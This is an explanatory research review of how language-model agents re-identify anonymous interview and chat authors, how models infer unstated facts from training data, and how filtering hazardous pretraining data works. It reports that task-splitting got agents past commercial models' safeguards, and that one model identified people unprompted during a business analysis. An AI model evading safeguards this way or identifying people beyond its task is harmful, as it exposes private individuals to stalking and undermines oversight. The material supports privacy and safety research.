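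The same problem affects attempts to identify chatbot users. Some services forward people's prompts to an AI company without saying who wrote them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could identify the authors from people's earlier conversations. With a setting that wrongly matched 10% of outsiders (people with no earlier conversations on file), at least one anonymous conversation was linked to the right person for 50–75% of users in a collection of programmers' chats, and for up to 10% in a more general collection. If a service had 10,000 users, all programmers, and the company had files on 100 of them, it might correctly link 50 to 75 of those 100 and wrongly match about 990 outsiders.

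That error rate might be tolerable for advertising. It would also be tolerable for a stalker or a police force that treats each match as a lead and spends a few more dollars checking it, but they would still investigate the people named by mistake.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. An agent matched six of them to specific publications, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 per attempt. Some of these were theses, which have a single author, but other matches only narrowed the interviewee down to a few co-authors.

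The agent rated seven matches as very high confidence. Li read the transcripts and publications and rejected one because the project described was probably still under review. Li expects more interviewees to become identifiable as their work is published. Being identified could hurt those who had criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that a journal might forbid.

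Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release. Its staff replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. They called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is a fair defence if participants understood the risk, but the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them. A scientist could also follow the advice by leaving out every name, without realising that describing a project was enough to identify them.

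Other researchers have repeated the attack. Lermen and colleagues tried it on 33 of the scientists. Their agent named nine correctly, as far as they could tell, named two wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Refusals lower the measured success rate, but another model or a rephrased request may get around them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the identities of six scientists. Li also found six, but neither study names them, so it is unclear whether they are the same people.

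In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. All these counts depend on researchers judging whether a match looks right, since they didn't ask the interviewees.

Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews with real people, so that they could test identification with known answers. The model used public facts about people who had once answered questions on Reddit under their own names. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones. The five best model configurations each correctly identified 47–48% of the subjects. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, so a company's safeguards may not apply. The subjects all had public web pages about themselves, so the rate for ordinary people would be lower.

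The artificial interviews also showed where the agents got their auxiliary information. Three models named 15–28% of the subjects without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. When a search returned a page naming the subject, the agents answered correctly 91% of the time. When they gave a wrong answer despite finding such a page, they named another specific person in 82% of cases.

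### Starting from a name

In some cases, the attacker already knows who someone is and wants to learn more about them. Chen and colleagues sort the information such an attacker can find into three tiers. The first is direct identifiers, such as an e-mail address that a search engine will return. The second is facts implied by a single text, as the mention of a hook turn implies that the writer lives in Melbourne. The third, which they call aggregated mosaic information, comes from combining sources.

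One volunteer's case is an example of the third tier. An agent started from the volunteer's homepage, which linked to a social media account about hobbies. Weekday posts came from cafés near an office in one city, and weekend posts came from another city. The volunteer also regularly reviewed expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these posts to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was, all of which the volunteer confirmed.

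Chen and colleagues first tested their agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, giving it only each person's name and affiliation. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of the facts were correct. With GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in five minutes, and 92% were correct. Human experts spent 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all of them correct.

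The agent found far more than the experts, but about seven of Gemini's 96 facts were false, and a reader would not know which. The experts also stopped after 18 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show how much they could have found in a full day. Computer scientists leave more public traces than most people, but a second test, on 30 volunteers with varied occupations, gave similar results. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were accurate.

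Chen and colleagues then tested two defenses against their own agent. They instructed the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, which blocked no requests at almost every stage and at most 7% at one stage with one model. They also planted misleading instructions and false facts in the pages the agent would read, as a victim might do on a personal homepage. This worked at most 0.23% of the time.

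Ko and colleagues found that a privacy instruction had a very different effect. They gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked them to find a named individual in the anonymous table. The instruction cut GPT-5's success rate from 85% to 2% and Claude 4.5's from 98% to 3%. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks Claude completed from 99% to 45%.

The difference probably comes from how much of the task a model was given at once. Ko and colleagues gave the model both tables and the request together. Chen and colleagues' agent divided the work into steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and each step looks like ordinary research. Li had split up the task in the same way to get past commercial models' safeguards.

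Even when a privacy instruction works, it may do more to hide the problem than to solve it. In Wen and Li's test, one lowered the agents' average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already returned the name, so anyone who could read the search log would have it too.

Models may also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models the same pairs of tables with an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-5. An analyst who isn't trying to identify anyone could therefore get a report that names a person.

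### Removing the clues from the text

If instructions to models are unreliable, a publisher can try to remove the clues before releasing the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the interviewee from each rewritten version. The table's last column gives the share of useful content that survived, measured by whether a model could still connect facts about the interviewee's background with what they had said.

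| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66% |
| Masking and replacing details that a search agent flags | 0–7 | 72–76% |
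| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Masking names, the usual practice, left about half or more of the interviewees identifiable. Random word replacement was the only method tested that has a mathematical guarantee, a form of differential privacy applied to each word. Its strictest setting protected all the interviewees, but only because it made the text useless.

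Li and colleagues' own method did best overall. It begins with an attack, in which an agent searches the web to find out which details in the transcript could lead to a person. Other models then mask those details and write vaguer replacements, so "hearing in Alpine beetles" might become "insect behaviour". The publisher is estimating K, the observer's auxiliary information in the earlier condition, by collecting some of it.

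Without that search, when the same method looked only for eight fixed attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth, the attackers identified 8 to 14 people instead of 0 to 6. The list had the same weakness as HIPAA's 18 identifiers, since it did not include research topics. But the search covers only what is online on the day it is run, and Li and colleagues accept that stronger attackers may find clues that theirs missed.

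Replacing true details with false ones is another option. Wen and Li tried it on 143 of their artificial interviews, chosen because at least one model had identified the subject. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%, compared with 62% after ordinary masking. Some models treated the false details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest, and still named the right person. False details also make a transcript less useful for research, particularly if readers don't know which details are false.

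Medical notes have the same problem. *DIRI* (2024) describes a model trained to match notes with patients in a database of several thousand. After standard tools had masked every identifier they could find, the model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient. An attacker would need the patient database, which a hospital employee might have but a stranger usually wouldn't. The result predates the search agents in the interview studies. Those agents can search the news for a patient's unusual accident or rare job.

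### Cheaper investigators or better ones

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have changed the cost of identifying people more than the skill required. They believe a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their methods use.

The cost figures support them. Running the agent on 100,000 accounts, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $100,000 to $400,000. Investigating 100,000 people at the pace of the investigators whom Paleka and colleagues hired would take about 200 years of full-time work. Someone with an agent can therefore look into everybody and then decide who is interesting, without having to choose targets first as an investigator does.

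The claim about skill is weaker. No investigator knows the traffic rules of every city and the research topics of every laboratory, and some models named people from memory alone. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models can detect signs of authorship in anonymised scientific text that human reviewers can't reliably detect. A large team of specialists might match a model's knowledge, but hiring one to identify a single anonymous author would make little sense, so the distinction between cost and skill matters little in practice.

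Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures make collecting data require more effort per person, which matters to someone who wants to screen a million accounts. They do little to protect someone a stalker has already singled out, because the stalker needs only that person's posts and can copy them by hand.

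## Models that infer unstated facts from scattered training data

When an agent identifies an interviewee, most of its clues are in the transcript or on web pages it has just opened. A language model also retains information from its training documents, and clues to a protected fact may be scattered across millions of them. An AI developer who deletes papers on a dangerous method from the training data is assuming that the model won't work out the method from the remaining documents. Researchers have tested this kind of inference by training models on documents that only hint at a hidden fact, and by training models entirely on old text to see whether they can arrive at later discoveries.

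### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model that had already learned a lot of geography, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a made-up label. One example put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney.

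That distance alone leaves a ring of possible places about 18,800 km around. A distance from another known city usually narrows the ring to two points, and a third distance shows which one is right. No example states that City 50337 is Paris, but a patient person with a globe could work it out. To rule out easy solutions, Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

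The researchers hid five cities this way (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with 5,045 examples for each. After training, they asked the model about the cities without putting any of the examples in the prompt. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten separately trained copies. The model could also use what it had inferred to pick a typical food, although the fine-tuning examples never mentioned food. When the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

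Inferring unstated facts from scattered training data is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts or patterns that are in its training data but not in the prompt. In the version Treutlein and colleagues define, the training documents all depend on the same hidden fact. The test questions also depend on that fact but take a different form from the documents, so a model that has only memorised the documents can't answer them.

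In the earlier condition for a successful deletion, S is the city's name, X is the set of distances, and K is the geography that GPT-3.5 already knew. X and K together reveal S, but a developer who read all 25,225 examples one at a time would find nothing to delete.

### Coins, functions and missing labels

The city test was one of five. The others hid facts that the model had to extract from numbers or computer code.

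| Hidden fact | What each training example showed | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a label stands for | A distance or direction to a known city | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| How biased a coin is | The outcome of a flip | Low accuracy, but some ability to tell 70% heads from 80% |
| A function, such as x + 14 | An input and its output | Defined most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
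| Which two of five functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the function | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin test shows that a model can combine many weak clues. One flip gives about 0.04 bits of evidence on whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4, Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the model's probabilities which of the two coins it had seen.

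The test with two unnamed functions is closer to what a developer would face. In the other tests, a label such as City 50337 appeared in every relevant example and marked what there was to learn about. Scientific papers don't attach a common label to every clue about a deleted method. Without a label, the models still did better than chance, but much worse than with one.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave it; they skipped the named functions task because of the cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples of the training data but was better at stating the fact behind them, so the improvement wasn't just a closer fit to the data. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that two models whose designs OpenAI has not published are weak evidence for a trend.

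Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on every task, and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums. Going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped. These results don't show that training is generally the better way to give a model clues, because the tasks were picked to suit training and the model had to answer without writing out any steps. A model that could write out its steps could do the trigonometry needed to locate a city from the distances. But the comparison does make it unlikely that the fine-tuned model was recalling stored distances and solving the puzzle as it answered, so it had probably formed the link between label and city during training.

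### Two facts that stay apart

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, tested an inference that looks much easier and found almost no sign that models made it. They trained models on the birth years of invented people with names like ReverentDawn. One document might state that one person was born in 2000, and another that a second person was born in the same year as the first. The model then had to give the second person's birth year.

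There were 20 possible years, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, was also right 5% of the time. Its accuracy was 6% when both facts appeared side by side in the same training document, and 100% when both were in the prompt. On five other kinds of question, its accuracy was within three percentage points of chance after training, and between 84.7% and 100% with the facts in the prompt.

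A likely reason for the difference is what training rewarded. Treutlein and colleagues' model had to predict thousands of distances, and the location of City 50337 helped with every one. Hu and colleagues' model could answer each training question by memorising a separate fact, and combining two facts made none of its predictions easier. If this is right, a model is more likely to infer a deleted fact that helps explain much of the remaining text than one that connects only a couple of documents.

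Hu and colleagues then taught the model to recall the relevant facts in writing before answering. This helped when it had to look up two people's birth years and compare them, but not when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. So the model mostly had trouble retrieving the facts, since it could reason well enough once it had them.

A later experiment also had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample replies. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written it, and asked for its name.

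GPT-4o reliably recognised only Pangolin. After seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before. It was better at describing the habit than at naming the chatbot. When Imran and colleagues trained models step by step to use such words, the model previously trained on the descriptions learned the habit more readily than one that hadn't been, so the descriptions had affected the model even though it couldn't connect the habit to the name.

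A model can also link unrelated facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences from training data. In their mathematical analysis, training favours solutions in which a certain matrix inside the model has a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. As a result, the model learns from few examples to associate two things, whether or not one causes the other.

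Suppose several chemists in the training data work on a certain compound and live in Basel. A model that learns of another chemist working on the compound may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that this chemist lives in Basel too. According to Huang and colleagues, the model would reach a correct conclusion about the compound in the same way. Someone trying to extract a deleted method from a model would therefore get some true steps and some false ones, with no sign of which were which.

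### Physics before Einstein

In these experiments, researchers wrote the clues themselves. An alternative is to train a model on real text from before a discovery. In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. A cutoff date also removes the discovery thoroughly, because it excludes every later textbook and paper that builds on it.

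Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and published versions of it under the name GPT-1900. He prompted it with observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on such experiments. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the energy of each electron depends on the light's colour rather than its brightness. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. Hla also gave the model one of the starting points of general relativity, Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

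In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. It did not develop the suggestion, and most of its answers failed. It often wrote sentences that sounded like nineteenth-century physics but did not connect the phenomena. It did not derive quantum theory or either theory of relativity.

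A single good phrase is weak evidence, since a reader who knows the right answer can usually find something like it among enough attempts. Hla also gave the model more help than the cutoff suggests. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which documents one version, Hla rewarded the model in training for good reasoning about the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off. Deciding which reasoning to reward probably takes some knowledge of how the puzzles were resolved. The lift was also a hint, because thinking of it was part of Einstein's achievement.

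The largest of these models at its release in April 2026 was talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. This cutoff is too late to test whether the model could arrive at relativity or quantum theory, because physicists had already worked out both. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but don't report that talkie arrived at any of them.

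Researchers tested whether models trained on this old text could learn to program, which nobody did in 1930. They put a few short programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved a few, all with one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests it had learned how to reverse an operation, though most of the solution came from the examples in the prompt.

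### Later text in old books

When such a model succeeds, it may have read the answer in its training data. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and list several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The page for another of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900.

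Later text often leaks into date-limited training data through the records used to date it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on text meant to end in 1913 and found that it had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced the leak to their main source, a collection of scanned library books. The catalogue may list a journal under the year of its first issue, so if the journal was founded before 1913, decades of later volumes can end up in the training data.

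*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840, but many of the files were twentieth-century editions that mixed modern notes into the old text in the same style. When an early version of the model was given the list of Qing dynasty reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it supplied the next one, which was adopted after 1840.

Modern models can pass on later ideas too. Hla used replies written by modern models to train GPT-1900 to hold conversations, and Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's answers.

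Luo and colleagues tried to measure how much had leaked by asking several models about historical events from before and after their cutoffs. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 53% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones, or about nine out of 1,025. It didn't give the right year for any of the nine. The figures for GPT-1900 were 13.5% and 0.2%.

These rates understate the leakage, because a model can't recall everything in its training data. If talkie recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, about 1.7% of the later events (0.9 divided by 53) were in its training data. The true share could well be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

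Leaked text mostly helps a model, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. GPT-1900 failed to derive relativity even though its training data may have included some later text. Had it succeeded, Hla would have had to search billions of words for even a brief mention of relativity before claiming that the model had derived it by reasoning. A developer who finds that a filtered model can describe a hazardous method must likewise determine whether the filter missed a document or the model inferred the method from permitted text. A better filter may fix the first problem, but fixing the second would also require deleting some of the permitted text.

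### Little to read

The failures are also hard to interpret because these models are generally weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The table includes Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, for comparison.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
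| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900, the model that Hla asked to explain the photoelectric effect, did no better than that on the harder set. The test is a little unfair to it, because the questions are in modern English and some assume modern knowledge. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in the style of an earlier century, GPT-1900's score rose by about four points. Still, a model that struggles with school science was unlikely to discover relativity, whatever larger models can do.

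Talkie has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and still does much worse, so size isn't the main limit. Old text is much scarcer than modern text, and much of it comes from error-filled scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple clean-up raised this to 70%. In April 2026 they estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is years behind the models people use today.

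Some researchers expect larger models to fail too. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of inventing those assumptions. On this view, Einstein had to guess at an explanation first, because there was hardly any data in which to find the pattern of general relativity.

There is some evidence that models can make good predictions without learning the rules behind them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Zhang reports that Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this by giving a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Treutlein and colleagues' models did find the rules behind simple arithmetic functions, even an unusual one like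 x + 883, but they struggled with more complex functions.

This evidence is too weak to support Zahavy's word "structurally", because one model's failure doesn't show that no language model could succeed. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, in which the system combined ideas from the literature and added some small new abstractions.

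That ability is more worrying for someone who filters training data. Reconstructing a deleted method may take much less originality than developing general relativity did. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible bomb design from open literature without discovering any new physics.

### Clues from people who knew the answer

The two kinds of test differ most in who wrote the training text. Treutlein and colleagues knew that City 50337 was Paris and calculated every distance from that fact. People who had never heard of relativity wrote the books in Hla's corpus, so the books contain only the clues that happened to be available in 1900.

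A filtered modern corpus falls in between. Most of its writers aren't trying to reveal the deleted method, but many know about it, and that knowledge influences what they write. A review article may skip approaches the field has abandoned, and a safety manual may warn against a particular combination of chemicals. A subject filter leaves many of these traces in place, whereas a historical cutoff removes them all, so the failures of models trained on old text probably make deletion look more effective than it is.

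The city test may instead overstate how well a model could infer deleted facts. It supplied thousands of clues about each hidden city and almost nothing else, and only the link between the label and the city was missing. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. If a developer deletes every description of a method, the model has no existing knowledge of the method to connect the clues to and has to assemble it from parts. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage this kind of inference in cases that matter for safety, though they noted that the variety of ordinary training data might make it easier.

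A method usually has several steps, which also helps the developer. If a model could infer each of five missing steps 56% of the time, as it did with the cities, and the steps were independent, it would get all five right only about 5.5% of the time. The protection weakens if a user can test each step separately, or if the deleted material covers only one step.

None of these experiments measured what a current model can do when it has time to reason. Treutlein and colleagues made their models answer without intermediate steps to test whether a model could learn something its developers would never see written down. A user who wants a deleted method has no reason to accept that restriction, and can ask the model to list what it knows or can paste relevant papers into the prompt. Even Hu and colleagues' models had little trouble combining facts given in the prompt.

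A closer test would use a harmless discovery that a grader can check, such as how a particular industrial catalyst works. A developer would train two large models on the same modern text, but remove every statement of the discovery from one model's copy, and let both reason at length about the problem. If the filtered model found the answer, the developer could remove or restore groups of related documents to see which ones made the answer possible. Training such models several times is expensive, which may be why the published tests use fine-tuning or small models. Developers who filter hazardous subjects have usually measured how much a model still knows afterwards, which costs less than testing how much it could work out.

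## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

The most direct test of whether permitted data can replace deleted data is to train two models that are identical except that one is trained without the deleted data. Several research groups have done this with text on medicine and biological threats, and with viral proteins. The filtered models were clearly worse at the deleted subject, by a margin that grew with model size, and about as good at almost everything else. This is the strongest evidence that an input-based safeguard can work. But anyone who has both the model and the deleted data can undo the filtering with little compute.

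### From word lists to single tokens

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need programs to decide what to remove. The simplest programs search for words on a list. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model compile such a list of specialised terms from some 15,000 papers related to biological threats. About 8.4% of their training documents contained at least two of the terms.

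A word list also catches harmless documents, such as a news story about a hospital outbreak. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a small model, called a classifier, on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous. The classifier read only the documents that the word list had flagged, so filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the main model.

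Filters still make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A developer might accept that, because missing hazardous documents can do more damage than removing harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed documents by trying to keep a small model from learning Spanish while it trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Leaving in even a few of the Spanish stories quickly made the filter less effective.

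Deleting whole documents is also crude, since a useful article may contain one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from French sentences quoted in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. One version of their method lets the model read the flagged tokens but never trains it to predict them. The other also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. The classifier that flags tokens has to consider the words on both sides of each one, because "virus" might come from a passage about computer security.

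Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time. When they added random errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful largely solved the problem for models trained with enough compute, but those models also lost some ability on harmless subjects.

Another approach keeps the hazardous documents but confines what the model learns from them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate module for each sensitive subject, which a developer can switch off after training or leave on for vetted users. This worked about as well as filtering when every document had a correct label. When half the labels were missing, a model trained with ordinary filtering was as good at the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model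 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model was only as good as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They then gave the models a public test of biology knowledge that is harmless itself but close to dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

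| Filter | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on both biology tests. When rating each answer separately, the filtered models scored close to that. On the multiple-choice version, they kept 50 to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may reflect real knowledge that the filter missed, and some may reflect skill at spotting likely answers. Filtering barely reduced general ability, and one filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

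In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false statements about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences on these tests.

The filter did not stop the models from using hazardous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text, made the models fail these questions. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

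Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes makes a model easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a bad request, whereas it learns technical facts from a few documents. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it's right, filtering should work best on specialised facts that few documents contain.

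### Larger models lose more

Filters might weaken as models grow, since a more capable model should be better at inferring what is missing. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical content rather than hazardous content, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, because models that small can't do anything dangerous.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. A model trained with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

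The second figure probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because a model never trained to produce medical words will predict them badly even if it has learned about disease. But the filtered models also scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. With token filtering, the largest model answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". At biology, it was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

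Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language from the training data. They suggest that a small model mostly learns grammar and the conventions of scientific writing from nuclear physics papers, and it could learn these equally well from other papers. A larger model has already learned them, so most of its further improvement has to come from the physics, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere.

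### Protein models that never saw a virus

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured more precisely how far permitted data can replace deleted data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters in these strings.

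Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on the full protein collection and others on the proteins left after applying one of four filters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection). The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8%).

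The most informative test was predicting the effects of mutations. Each model ranked altered versions of a protein by how well it predicted they would work. Its score was the correlation between that ranking and the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Maiwald and colleagues used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The table shows how much the average score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

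| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |
| Share of the gain kept | 36% | 99% |

The unfiltered models could learn about viral proteins from both viral and other proteins, while the filtered models had only the other proteins. If the filtered models could have learned the same things from those, they would have kept 100% of the gain on viral proteins, and if they could have learned nothing relevant, close to zero. The 36% is therefore an estimate of how far the remaining data substituted for the removed data as the models grew. The 99% shows that the filter did not simply make the models worse at everything.

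The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. But even at 60%, two-fifths of the improvement would not have come from the permitted data.

How well other proteins can substitute for the removed data also seems to depend on what the model is predicting. In the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus or viral protein functions more than it hurt predictions of whether the protein stays stable. This is likely because the same physics keeps all proteins folded, so a model can learn about stability from any organism, while what makes a virus successful is more specific to viruses.

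### Why the gap grew

Removing all viral proteins lowered the average viral score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. In the smaller models the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest filtered model therefore fell furthest behind its unfiltered counterpart, whereas it should have come closest if capable models simply filled the gap. The larger filtered models did extract more from the permitted proteins, as expected from Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, but the larger unfiltered models gained even more from the viral proteins.

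This is good evidence against the claim that filtering becomes pointless as models improve, but it doesn't show that a filtered model stays safe. The filtered protein models still gained 0.071 on viral proteins without training on any, and a safeguard has to keep a model's ability below some dangerous level, however good an unfiltered model would be.

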